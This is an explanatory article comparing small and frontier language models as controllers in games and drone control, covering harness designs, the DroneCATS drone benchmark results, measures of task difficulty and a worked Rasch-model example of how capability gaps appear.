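# Capability gaps between small and frontier language models in games and robot control

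## Language models as controllers, and what counts as small

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program that takes in text, and now usually images, and produces text in reply. Since about 2022, researchers have also used language models as controllers. The model receives a description of a situation and replies with an action. Software carries out the action, and the model receives a description of the result. Language models have played board games and video games this way, moved robot arms in simulators and flown real drones. A control task is one in which a model repeatedly observes a game, simulator or machine and chooses its next action.

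A language model that runs on a laptop may do about as well as the best models on an easy version of a control task and almost never finish a harder version. The capability gap between two models is the difference in their performance on the same task under the same conditions. Size sometimes explains the gap, but a model's score also depends on what exactly it had to decide, the software around it and how its developer trained it. Published comparisons often change several of these at once.

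### One turn of the loop

Snake is a convenient example because little happens in each move. The player steers a snake around a grid, scores a point and grows longer with each apple, and loses by hitting a wall or another snake. In early 2025, ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests for AI systems, ran *SnakeBench*, an experiment in which 50 language models played about 2,800 games against each other.

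At the start of each turn, software writes the state of the game into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt shows the ten-by-ten board in plain characters, with numbered rows and columns and different symbols for apples, heads and tails. It also gives the coordinates of the apples and both snakes, the rules, and the model's stated reason for its previous move. The blog post *Snakebench* (2025) reproduces one such prompt, which even specifies that (0,0) is at the bottom left and (9,9) at the top right. The model answers up, down, left or right. The software then moves both snakes at once, checks for apples and collisions, and writes the next prompt from the new board.

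ARC Prize published the reasoning behind one move by DeepSeek's model. The model's snake was at (3,4) and an apple was at (3,3). The model identified the apple as directly below, evaluated left and right as alternatives, determined that the enemy at (1,5) was not in the way, and chose to move down.

The model has no memory between turns, so each prompt must include anything it needs to remember. The prompt repeats the model's last reason because, without it, models lost track of what they were doing over long games. The board also stays still while the models write, unlike in the arcade version, so a slow reply does no harm here, though a drone may lose its target while waiting for one.

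Performance already varied widely among the models of early 2025, which are now old. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's model, both trained to reason at length before answering, won 78% of their games against other models. Weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo often crashed within the first few turns.

The software around the model is called the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an "agentic" language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness builds the prompts, interprets the replies and keeps the records, and it may add memory, tools or planning. A score measures the model and harness together, and changing the harness alone can change the score substantially. ARC Prize could have limited the models to legal moves, for instance, but the foundation points out that the more such help a developer adds, the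 less the game tests the model.

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the starting state to success, failure or the time limit. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the model completes the whole task. A progress score also gives credit for completing part of it, so the two measures can differ widely for the same play. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in the game Edge Surf with a target of 800 points. One attempt reached 751 and the next reached 893. The 751-point attempt counts as a failure in the success rate but is nearly complete on a progress score.

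### Three designs

In SnakeBench, the model makes every move. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot programs written by AI, compares this arrangement with two others, using the example of a household robot told to put a moka pot on the stove.

If the model picks each action, it repeatedly turns camera images and the instruction directly into motor commands until the pot is on the burner. Most models that control robot arms this way have been specially trained on demonstrations. In a game, the actions are simpler, such as a key press or a direction, and a general-purpose model can produce them as text.

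The model can also command lower-level controllers. For example, it chooses "pick up pot" and then "place on stove" from a menu of skills, and other software works out how the arm should move. Drones suit this approach because an autopilot already keeps the aircraft stable. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) reports a demonstration in which models from five providers each received a single message asking them to take off, choose a compass direction by rolling an imaginary die, fly one metre that way and land. All five managed it on both aircraft tested, in twenty attempts altogether.

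The model can instead write a program that controls the robot or game. For the moka pot, the program would find the pot in the image, estimate its position, choose a grasp on the handle, lift the pot, move it above the burner, lower it and release it. The model doesn't have to be running while the program does this. If the grasp slips, the model can read the record of the attempt, correct the faulty lines and try again.

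Many systems fall in between. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the model picks a point in the camera image and a distance at each step, and a simple rule-based controller flies the drone there. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), the model writes the rules of a board game as a program, and a conventional search algorithm uses that program to find moves. "The Duck", a winning entry described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), is a small model that writes and runs Python code at every turn but still takes its actions one at a time.

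Results from one design do not carry over to another, because the model does different work in each. A model that picks moves has to produce a legal one every time. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that illegal moves caused 78% of the losses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in a chess competition. A program that encodes the rules correctly avoids this problem, but somebody has to be able to write it.

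How much work is left to the model also depends on the functions it is given. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to write programs for simulated robot arms. In the easier versions, the programs could call functions in which engineers had already combined the perception, geometry and motion steps. In the harder versions, the models had to assemble those steps from basic functions, such as one that calculates joint angles, and average success fell. The drone demonstration is closer to the easier versions. Every model passed, so it shows that the arrangement works but is almost no help in judging which model is better.

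The ranking of two models can even reverse depending on how they are used. Park and colleagues had each model control four simulated drones in two ways, for 30 episodes each. When the model chose the actions for all four drones itself, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 4 episodes and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B in 11. When the model instead wrote instructions for four other models that flew the drones, GPT-5 succeeded in 18 and Qwen3.5-9B in 13. Thirty episodes is a small sample, and the second difference could be luck.

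Lou and colleagues found a similar result on 16 one-player text games. Choosing moves directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash earned an average reward of 0.673, against 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with its reasoning set to high. When Flash instead wrote a program for each game, the programs averaged 0.870, higher than all three. They beat GPT-5.2 on three games, lost on five and tied on eight. This does not make Flash the better model, because it revised each program about 89 times on average, with feedback from the game, and the larger models had no such practice.

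A fairer test uses the same model for both designs. Qiu and colleagues did this with Qwen3.8-27B on 31 hard game tasks played from the screen in real time. The model's mean progress was 26.5% when it chose the actions and 32.3% when it wrote programs. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favour of direct play to 13 in favour of programs, so there may be no average difference. The budgets also differed, since direct play got one three-minute episode while the program score is the best of up to eight one-minute runs. But the programs did better on 20 tasks and worse on 8, and a model's score on a task under one design is a poor guide to its score under the other.

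These differences shrink once a task becomes easy for the models. *Tycho* (2026), a study of the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, compared models that reason directly about each game with models that also build a working program of its rules. For Claude Opus 4.8, the choice of method changed the score by up to 9.4 points. Newer models, including GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2, finish the public games with either method, with four exceptions, so the remaining difference is in how many actions they need.

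### Small models and frontier models

A language model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and the model uses to compute its replies. Openly released models often include this count in their names. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, for example, has about 9 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 18 gigabytes of memory, which is generally too much for a phone but not for a good home computer.

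*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and replies fast enough there to be practical for one user. Every other model is large. Belcak and colleagues preferred this definition to a fixed parameter count because hardware improves, and a model that needs a data centre today may run on a laptop in a few years. As of 2025, they were comfortable counting most models under 10 billion parameters as small. The paper argues that small models can take over much of the work now done by large ones, but its definition does not depend on that argument. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) adopts the definition and keeps the 10 billion figure for 2026.

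The same authors define a frontier model as one of the most capable available, with results at or near the best on several benchmarks (standard tests). The models that meet this definition change as new ones are released. In September 2026, Park and colleagues counted GPT-5 among their frontier models. Tom's Hardware reported that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, finished the puzzle game Portal that same month, with the game paused during the model's reasoning.

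"Small" is defined by hardware, while "frontier" is defined by results. Researchers choose frontier models for their scores, so these models will usually beat small ones, but a win alone does not show that size was the reason. Many models are neither small nor frontier. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, is too big to count as small and not good enough to count as frontier.

Outsiders can't check the size of most leading models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their main models. Lou and colleagues call Gemini 2.5 Pro "much larger" than Flash, which is very likely true, but outsiders can only guess how much larger it is.

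### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Studies often report that "larger" models did better when they compared something other than size. They commonly compare open models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones, which are available only through the developer's own service. Fu and colleagues found that closed models consistently wrote better robot programs, but their open models ranged from 7 billion parameters to more than 235 billion, and their closed ones included Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheap version in its family. Open models can also be large. The frontier model in the study by Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2, is open. In SnakeBench, the open models DeepSeek-R1 and a 405-billion-parameter Llama finished second and third, ahead of the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

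Another kind of comparison is between a developer's cheap tier and its top tier, such as Flash and Pro or Haiku and Opus. The cheap model is probably smaller, but the two may also differ in their training and in how long they reason before answering. Reasoning time can matter more than the tier. In Lou and colleagues' text games, Gemini Pro scored 0.034 higher than Gemini Flash, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.635 with reasoning switched off and 0.844 with it set to high, a gap about six times as large. The winner of SnakeBench, o3-mini, was not a top-tier model.

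That leaves comparisons between sizes within one model family, such as the Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. These models come from one developer and one generation, and researchers can run them all with the same harness. Only these comparisons come close to isolating size, but other things still change along with it. Belcak and colleagues point out that studies of size usually assume a constant architecture (the model's internal layout), whereas developers get better small models by giving them a different one. Some small models also learn from a large model's outputs, so part of their ability comes from the larger model.

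The models also need equal preparation. Researchers use a zero-shot model as released, without training it on the task. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples from a particular kind of task, and it can turn a small model that always fails into one that often succeeds. Comparing a fine-tuned small model with a zero-shot large one is sensible for someone deciding which to put on a drone, but it doesn't show how much the extra parameters improve performance.

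## A worked case: ten models flying drones

Park and colleagues at NAVER Cloud, part of a Korean internet company, compared ten models flying drones on the same missions through the same harness. They published the study in September 2026 and had revised it by mid-October. Their benchmark, DroneCATS, is named for commanding, approaching, tracking and searching.

Four of the ten are frontier models: Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5 and Gemini Robotics-ER 2, which Google designed for robots. Four are the Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The other two are Nvidia's Cosmos3-Edge-2B as released and a copy the researchers fine-tuned to fly.

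### The flights

At each step, the model receives an instruction such as "go to the black chair", the latest picture from the drone's forward camera and a list of its last five actions. It replies with one of four actions. "Go" is the command described earlier, which specifies a point in the picture and a distance to fly. "Rotate" turns the drone on the spot by up to 90 degrees. "Think" keeps the drone in place and lets the model reason at length about the next step. "Finished" declares that the drone has arrived.

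The four single-drone tasks differ in whether the target is visible at the start and whether it moves. In "approach", the target is in view and stays still. In "search", it stays still but the drone starts facing away from it. In "track", the target is in view and moves along a one-way route. In "search + track", the drone has to find a moving target and then follow it.

A run succeeds if the model declares arrival at least once while the drone is within a set distance of the target and the target is visible to the camera. The distance varies by episode and is 5 metres in the outdoor flights that the paper illustrates. A run fails if the model never declares arrival, even if the drone flies right up to the target. Each run stops after 300 seconds.

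False declarations carry no penalty beyond the time they take. In the runs for the paper's first version, about three quarters of the 15,714 declarations the models made within the time limit were wrong. A model that succeeds has therefore declared at a suitable moment, but it may also have declared at several unsuitable ones.

Each task has 20 episodes, ten on a residential map and ten on a campus map, both in the AirSim simulator. Every model flew all 80 episodes twice, for a total of 160 runs per model.

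### One drone

| Model | All tasks | Approach | Search | Track | Search + track | Reached target | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 64.4 | 87.5 | 67.5 | 55 | 47.5 | 72.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 47.5 | 70 | 50 | 65 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55 | 55 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 65 | 71.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.2 | 57.5 | 47.5 | 40 | 40 | 51.2 | 2.9 |
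| Qwen3.5-27B | 39.4 | 60 | 45 | 25 | 27.5 | 40.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.2 | 32.5 | 15 | 32.5 | 5 | 63.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.2 | 12.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 | 0.8 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26.2 | 0.6 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, fine-tuned | 31.2 | 35 | 35 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 0.6 |

The first five columns of numbers are success rates in per cent. In the Qwen family, the success rate rises with size, from 0% at 2 billion parameters to 6.2% at 4 billion, 21.2% at 9 billion and 39.4% at 27 billion. The frontier models range from 46.2% to 64.4%.

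Chance could produce much of the spread among the frontier models. For the first version of the paper, the researchers ran Gemini 3.7 Flash through the 80 episodes three times under identical settings, and it succeeded in 46, 50 and 35 of them. That range of 19 percentage points is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst frontier models in the table. The rise from 0% to 39.4% within the Qwen family is twice as large as that range.

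The "reached target" column counts every run in which the drone came close enough, whether or not the model declared arrival. By that measure, results no longer rise steadily with model size. The 9-billion model reached the target in 63.1% of runs and the 27-billion model in only 40.6%. The larger model had the higher success rate because nearly all of its arrivals counted as successes, compared with only about a third of the smaller model's. The 27-billion model's median run ended 7.2 metres from the target, so it often stopped only slightly too far away.

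One pair of flights from the first version illustrates the difference. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.5-2B both received the instruction "go to the cyclist" from 16.1 metres away, and both took the same path in. Gemini declared arrival and held its position 2.8 metres from the cyclist. Qwen came closer, to 2.53 metres, but never declared arrival and kept flying until time ran out.

That first version claimed that small models often reach the target more reliably than frontier models. The claim was based largely on the 9-billion-parameter model, which had reached the target in 90% of approach episodes. In the revised results across all tasks, that model reached the target less often than three of the four frontier models, and most of its runs still fail after it reaches the target.

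Park and colleagues attribute these losses to poor instruction-following. The harness explains the four actions in a system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request, and a model has to keep applying them throughout the flight. The researchers also gave the models SysBench, a test of whether a model continues to obey its system prompt over a long conversation. Across the nine models used as released, the rank correlation between SysBench scores and the share of arrivals that became successes was 0.95, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The rank correlation between SysBench scores and how often the models reached the target was only 0.62.

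Nine models are too few to establish the cause. Models that follow system prompts well tend to be better at many other things, and the correlation cannot separate these. Declaring arrival also requires the model to judge distance from a picture. The first version's prompt included an instruction to wait until the target filled much of the frame. Gemini Robotics-ER 2 once declared arrival when a car was in the centre of the picture but still 11.4 metres away, so it evidently could make the declaration but misjudged when to make it.

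### The cost of a slow reply

The frontier models rank differently when the targets move. Gemini 3.7 Flash takes 3.5 seconds per reply, and its success rate fell from 87.5% on approach to 55% on track. Claude Opus 5 takes 2.9 seconds and fell from 57.5% to 40%. Gemini Robotics-ER 2 and GPT-5 take 2.0 and 1.4 seconds, and each scored 7.5 percentage points higher on track than on approach. Park and colleagues conclude that latency, the time between an observation and the returned action, determines which frontier model does best on moving targets.

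The controller settings in the first version make this plausible. In each step, the drone flew at most 3 metres over 2.5 seconds, then waited for the model's next reply. A 3.5-second delay therefore limited it to 3 metres every 6 seconds, or 0.5 metres per second, while a 1.4-second delay allowed up to 0.77 metres per second. The targets moved at 0.15 or 0.3 metres per second, so even the slow models could catch up in principle. But they had less margin for a wrong turn, and the controller shortened the steps near the target.

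Replying quickly does not guarantee a good result. Qwen3.5-27B answers in 1.0 second, faster than any frontier model, but still fell from 60% on approach to 25% on track. The measured delay also includes the service that runs the model, so a busy server or a slow connection counts against the model.

The setup can matter a lot here. GPT-5 succeeded in 15% of tracking episodes in the first version and 62.5% in the revision. The two versions differ in several ways, so the reason for the increase is unclear. However, the researchers had noticed that success fell, mostly on moving targets, when the computer running the simulation was overloaded and the control loop slowed down.

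The "think" action was meant to let a model slow down only when it needed to. The models used it 1,797 times in the first version, with no measurable benefit. When a drone had lost sight of its target, it found the target again within three steps after 13.5% of "think" actions and 13.4% of other actions.

### The same models elsewhere

The researchers repeated the single-drone tests on a street map in another simulator, Isaac Sim. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 46% of runs there and Qwen3.5-27B in 14%, the reverse of their order in AirSim. Slow replies also hurt performance less than in AirSim. Success therefore rises steadily with model size on the two AirSim maps, but not in drone flying in general.

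The harness also affects performance. Park and colleagues flew Gemini 3.7 Flash on the residential map with their own agent, which has the model point at the picture, and with one modelled on another benchmark, MissionBench, which has it pick a direction, such as forward or left, and an amount. Both agents succeeded in 9 of 10 episodes of the approach task. On the track task, the pointing agent succeeded in 5 of 10 and the other in none. Across all four tasks, the pointing agent succeeded in 22 of 40 episodes and the other in 13.

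MissionBench provides a partial check on the effect of size. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on simulated missions such as reading a licence plate or following a road. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 34.8% of missions, compared with 84.4% for humans. The paper reports gains from larger models, but the differences between model families are much bigger than a simple size effect would suggest. Gemma-4-31B, an open model with about 31 billion parameters, succeeded in 26.7% of missions, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 3.3% and GPT-5.4 in 2.0%.

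### Training a 2-billion model to fly

Cosmos3-Edge-2B replies faster than any other model in the study, but as released it never succeeded. Park and colleagues fine-tuned it without using any pictures from the benchmark. They took public images with a measured depth for every pixel and had a vision-language model mark a target in each one. They then used a simple rule to calculate the right drone action from the target's position and depth, and mixed these examples with general instruction data.

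Training raised the model's success rate from 0% to 31.2%, above the 21.2% of the untrained Qwen3.5-9B. Nearly all of the improvement came from the model learning to declare that it had arrived. It had already reached the target in 26.2% of runs before training. Afterwards it reached the target in 32.5%, and almost all of those runs counted as successes. A model of this size can therefore do the task some of the time, although the trained model still reached the target only about half as often as Qwen3.5-9B.

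On real drones, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 55% of flights and beat the frontier models. Its reply time of 0.6 seconds probably helped, since the researchers found that delay and hardware limits mattered more in real flight than in simulation. But they flew only five episodes for each model and task, so one lucky flight raises a task score by 20 points. The frontier models also weren't fine-tuned, so the results don't isolate the effect of model size.

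### Commanding four drones

In the other half of the study, a commander model directs a team of four drones. It sees the picture from each drone, each drone's last action and an overhead map. It writes a separate order for each drone, such as to fly to the leftmost sign and report what is written there. A separate model flies each drone with the same four actions as before. The commander writes new orders every few steps and whenever a drone signals that it has finished.

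The missions come in three levels of ten episodes each:

- At the easy level, one of four cars has the licence plate named in the instruction. Each drone can fly up to a car and read its plate, so the commander has little to do.
- At the medium level, four corridors each end in a sign, and one sign matches the instruction. The commander has to send the drones down different corridors.
- At the hard level, three red signs show numbers. The drones have to read all three, and the commander has to add them up and send a drone into the corridor marked with the total.

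In one successful hard episode, three drones stayed parked at the red signs they had read while the commander sent the fourth into the corridor marked 58.

| Commander | Easy | Medium | Hard | All levels | Same model flying all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 100 | 80 | 93.3 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 86.7 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 100 | 90 | 40 | 76.7 | 53.3 |
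| GPT-5 | 100 | 70 | 10 | 60.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80 | 80 | 0 | 53.3 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90 | 30 | 10 | 43.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70 | 60 | 0 | 43.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90 | 50 | 10 | 50.0 | 3.3 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 50 | 40 | 10 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, fine-tuned | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| No commander | 100 | 60 | 10 | 56.7 | – |

Gemini Robotics-ER 2, an excellent pilot, flew the drones in every one of these episodes, whichever model gave the orders, so the scores partly reflect its skill. With this pilot, Qwen3.5-2B scored 90% on easy missions, close to Gemini 3.7 Flash's 100%. It fell behind as the missions got harder, scoring 50% against 100% and then 10% against 80%.

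In the last row, the pilots had no commander and succeeded in 100% of easy episodes, 60% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones. With the 2-billion-parameter commander, the team succeeded in one fewer episode at each of the easy and medium levels and the same number at the hard level, so there is no sign that its orders helped. Its 90% on easy missions is best read as a measure of the pilots' model, Gemini Robotics-ER 2.

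The swap of pilots also weakens one of the paper's main conclusions. Park and colleagues found that every model used as released did better as a commander than when it flew all four drones itself. Flying all four is hard. Qwen3.5-27B gave all four drones the same point and distance in 75% of its "go" actions, although each camera showed a different scene. The frontier models rarely did this, but they took about 7 seconds to produce four actions, so the team moved only about eight times a minute, compared with 29 times with separate pilots. However, when Qwen3.5-2B's success rate rose from 3.3% to 50% as a commander, a much stronger model had also taken over the flying. Only Gemini Robotics-ER 2 had the same pilot in both arrangements. It rose from 16 successes to 23 out of 30, which suggests a real benefit but could be chance (p ≈ 0.1).

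### What ten episodes can show

With ten episodes per level, one success changes a score by 10 points. The standard formula for error bars is also unreliable with so few episodes. It gives a score of 10 out of 10 a margin of error of zero, although a commander with a true success rate of 75% would get that score in about one in 18 sets of ten episodes. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this formula for small tests of language models and recommend methods that remain reliable with few data points.

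Fisher's exact test suits a comparison of two commanders. At the hard level, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 8 of 10 flights and Qwen3.5-2B in 1 of 10. If the choice of commander made no difference, all 167,960 ways of distributing the 9 successes among the 20 flights would be equally likely. Qwen3.5-2B gets one success or none in 460 of them, and Gemini 3.7 Flash gets one or none in another 460. The chance of a split at least this uneven is therefore 920 divided by 167,960, or about 0.005.

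At the easy level, the same two models succeeded in 10 and 9 of their 10 flights. With only one failure between them, a split at least this uneven was certain (p = 1), so the result is no evidence that Gemini is the better commander on easy missions. It also doesn't show that the two are equal, because ten episodes per model could easily miss a moderate difference.

The hard-level result has better support than the most striking pair in the table, since picking one pair from ten models will sometimes produce a small p-value by luck. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 together succeeded in 16 of 20 hard episodes, while the five open models used as released succeeded in 3 of 50. In all 16 of the Gemini and Claude successes, the commander had written the correct total in its orders before a drone arrived. Other commanders often succeeded without stating the right total, so their drones seem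 to have entered the right corridor by chance.

Not every frontier model outperformed the small models at the hard level. GPT-5 had a 10% success rate, the same as the 2-billion-parameter model and the team with no commander. Gemini Robotics-ER 2 had a 40% success rate, and the gap between it and the two leading models, at 80%, could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17).

Part of the explanation may be how long the models reasoned. GPT-5 commanded the drones with its reasoning effort set to low. When the researchers switched off reasoning for Claude Opus 5, its hard-level score fell from 80% to 40%, though ten episodes are too few to establish that drop either. The study does not show how GPT-5 would have done at a higher setting, so its 10% score should not be taken as the model's limit.

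The fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model did far worse as a commander than any other model. It succeeded in 1 of 30 episodes, compared with 10 for the same model before fine-tuning (p ≈ 0.006). The team with no commander succeeded in 17, so the model's orders hurt the team. Fine-tuning had taught it to answer a picture with a flight action, which may be why it failed at writing orders for other models. Its scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same after fine-tuning, so they didn't predict this failure.

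## Task difficulty and where the gap shows

The commanders in the drone study scored similarly on easy missions but very differently on hard ones. Difficulty can explain this pattern only if it can be measured independently of the gap. If a task counts as hard because small models fail it, then "small models fail hard tasks" is true by definition and doesn't help predict whether they will fail a new task.

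### Four measures of difficulty

The simplest measure of difficulty is the level a designer assigned. The drone missions came with three levels, and the card game Slay the Spire has numbered difficulty settings. Designers set these before any model plays, so they don't depend on the models' results. But game designers have human players in mind, and a level that is easy for people may be hard for a model.

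*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the game company Krafton, tested 15 models on 12 popular video games. One was Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing word tiles around a board. The study used only the game's first stage, which all three human novices cleared. Eleven of the 15 models never cleared it, including GPT-4o and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

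Another possible measure of difficulty is how long people take to master a task. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) compares six games that take people from seconds to years to master. As expected, models did well on BabyAI, which takes seconds and involves walking around a small grid and picking up coloured objects, and terribly on NetHack, a very long and unforgiving dungeon game that takes years. Human learning time matches model performance less well in the middle of the range. Baba Is AI, a simplified Baba Is You, and MiniHack, a set of short tasks built from NetHack, both take people hours, but the leading models of 2024 made fair progress in Baba Is AI and very little in MiniHack.

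Some games are easier for human novices than for models, while others are harder. In Orak, all three novices finished the Super Mario course, while no model averaged more than 38% of the distance. Only one novice beat the built-in opponent in StarCraft II, a strategy game, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro won all their matches against it.

A human baseline also depends on which players it includes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions the model took in each puzzle level with the median among players who completed that level. Astra took fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. Because the median leaves out everyone who gave up, a level that only the best players finish can have a low baseline and look easy.

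A third approach is to list the abilities a task requires. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, rebuilt 100 casual games from the Apple App Store and Steam and rated each from 0 to 5 on seven abilities: visual processing, timing and coordination, memory, planning, working out hidden rules, physical reasoning and reasoning about other characters. On planning, Whack-a-Mole rates 0 and high-level chess rates 4. The ratings follow written descriptions and don't depend on how well humans or machines play. Three of the researchers rated every game separately and agreed well overall (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), though agreement on the least reliable ability was only 0.56. Counting the abilities a game needs gives a rough measure of its difficulty, but this treats all abilities as interchangeable, when a model may be excellent at one and very poor at another.

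Finally, researchers can infer difficulty from the models' own scores. This captures whatever is hard for models, including things that no designer or human player would notice. But the method is circular if researchers then use that difficulty to explain the same scores. To avoid this, they can estimate a task's difficulty from one group of models and use the estimate to predict how other models will do.

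### How a constant difference in ability can look like no gap

Exam researchers have a simple formula for relating ability to difficulty, known as the Rasch model or the one-parameter logistic model. It places every test-taker's ability and every task's difficulty on the same scale, and gives the probability of success as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its probability of success is 50%. The probability depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Suppose a small model has an ability of 0 and a frontier model has an ability of 2.

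| Task difficulty | Ability 0 | Ability 2 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95% | 99% | 4 |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 46 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 4 |

The difference in ability is 2 in every row, but a chart of success rates would appear to show no gap, then a large gap, then no gap again. At difficulty −3 both models are near the ceiling, where almost every model succeeds, and at difficulty 5 both are near the floor, where almost every model fails. The gap is widest when the difficulty is halfway between the two abilities. If the abilities differ by d, the largest possible gap in success rate is (exp(d/2) − 1) / (exp(d/2) + 1), which is 46 percentage points when d is 2.

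At every difficulty, the frontier model's odds of success (successes divided by failures) are exp(2), or about 7.4, times the small model's. On the easy task, the small model fails about once in 21 attempts and the frontier model about once in 149. That difference hardly shows on a chart, but it would matter a lot to someone flying thousands of delivery drones.

A small experiment is also unlikely to detect the gap on very easy or very hard tasks. With about 20 episodes per model, Fisher's exact test would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at difficulty 1. At difficulty −3 or 5, it would need roughly 300 episodes per model to have the same chance, and few studies of control tasks run that many on one task.

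The formula assumes that a single number describes a model's ability, so a model that is better than another on one task is better on all of them, by an amount that depends on the difficulty. The stronger model also never falls behind in two common extensions of the formula. One lets some tasks separate strong and weak models more sharply than others. The other adds a minimum success rate for tasks that a model can pass by luck, such as the drone mission in which a team with no commander picked the right corridor in one episode out of ten. If two models swap places between tasks by more than chance can explain, a single number isn't enough to describe their abilities.

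The formula also describes success or failure in a whole task, but many game scores measure partial progress. Covering 30% of a Super Mario course is not the same as having a 30% chance of finishing it. When every tested model fails a task, the scores only put a lower limit on its difficulty, so the task could be just beyond the best model's ability or far beyond it.

### Small models across Orak's games

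Orak covers the widest range of games of any study here that includes small models. Six of its 15 models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The rest are two open models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1, and closed models including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models received the state of each game as text. The table gives the best average score in each group, as a percentage of the maximum for that game.

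| Game | Best small model | Best other model | Human novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest Dungeon | 88.8 | 93.7 | 90.3 |
| Super Mario | 31.8 | 38.0 | 100 |
| Street Fighter III | 23.3 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| Ace Attorney | 35.7 | 91.7 | 87.8 |
| Her Story | 8.5 | 74.9 | 72.6 |
| Baba Is You, first stage | 20.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Slay the Spire | 5.0 | 51.9 | 52.9 |
| 2048 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| Pokémon Red | 0 | 88.9 | 86.1 |
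| Minecraft | 0 | 75.0 | 70.8 |
| Stardew Valley | 0 | 92.3 | 69.8 |
| StarCraft II | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |

The gap ranges from 5 points in Darkest Dungeon to 100 in StarCraft II. Each average comes from 3 to 20 attempts, and picking the best model in each group somewhat inflates the scores in both columns.

Darkest Dungeon appears to have a ceiling effect. Qwen-2.5-7B, the best small model, scored within two points of the human novices, and the frontier models had little room to do better. But two other small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Minitron-4B, scored zero.

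The gap is nearly as narrow in Super Mario, though every model covered only between 19% and 38% of the course. In Orak's version, Mario runs to the right automatically, and the model only chooses how high to jump, based on the coordinates of the obstacles. The abilities that make Gemini 2.5 Pro a better model in general seem to help little with this. A narrow gap can therefore also mean that the task barely uses the abilities that separate the models, in which case changing its difficulty would not necessarily widen the gap.

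Whether a task is too hard to show a gap also depends on which models are compared. In Minecraft, where the model writes JavaScript to gather materials and craft an item, all six small models and both models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero. Comparing a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion one would have shown no gap, but GPT-4o-mini, a cheap closed model, succeeded 46% of the time. In Stardew Valley, a farming game, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which scored zero in Minecraft, averaged 40.9%, though with very large variation between attempts.

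BALROG measured the same thing with older models, from 2024. Given text descriptions of six games, the Llama models improved with size, from an average progress of 6.7% at 1 billion parameters to 10.1% at 3 billion, 15.1% at 8 billion and 27.9% at 70 billion. A 90-billion version, which is essentially the 70-billion model with added parts for reading images, scored 27.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of all the models, at 32.6%.

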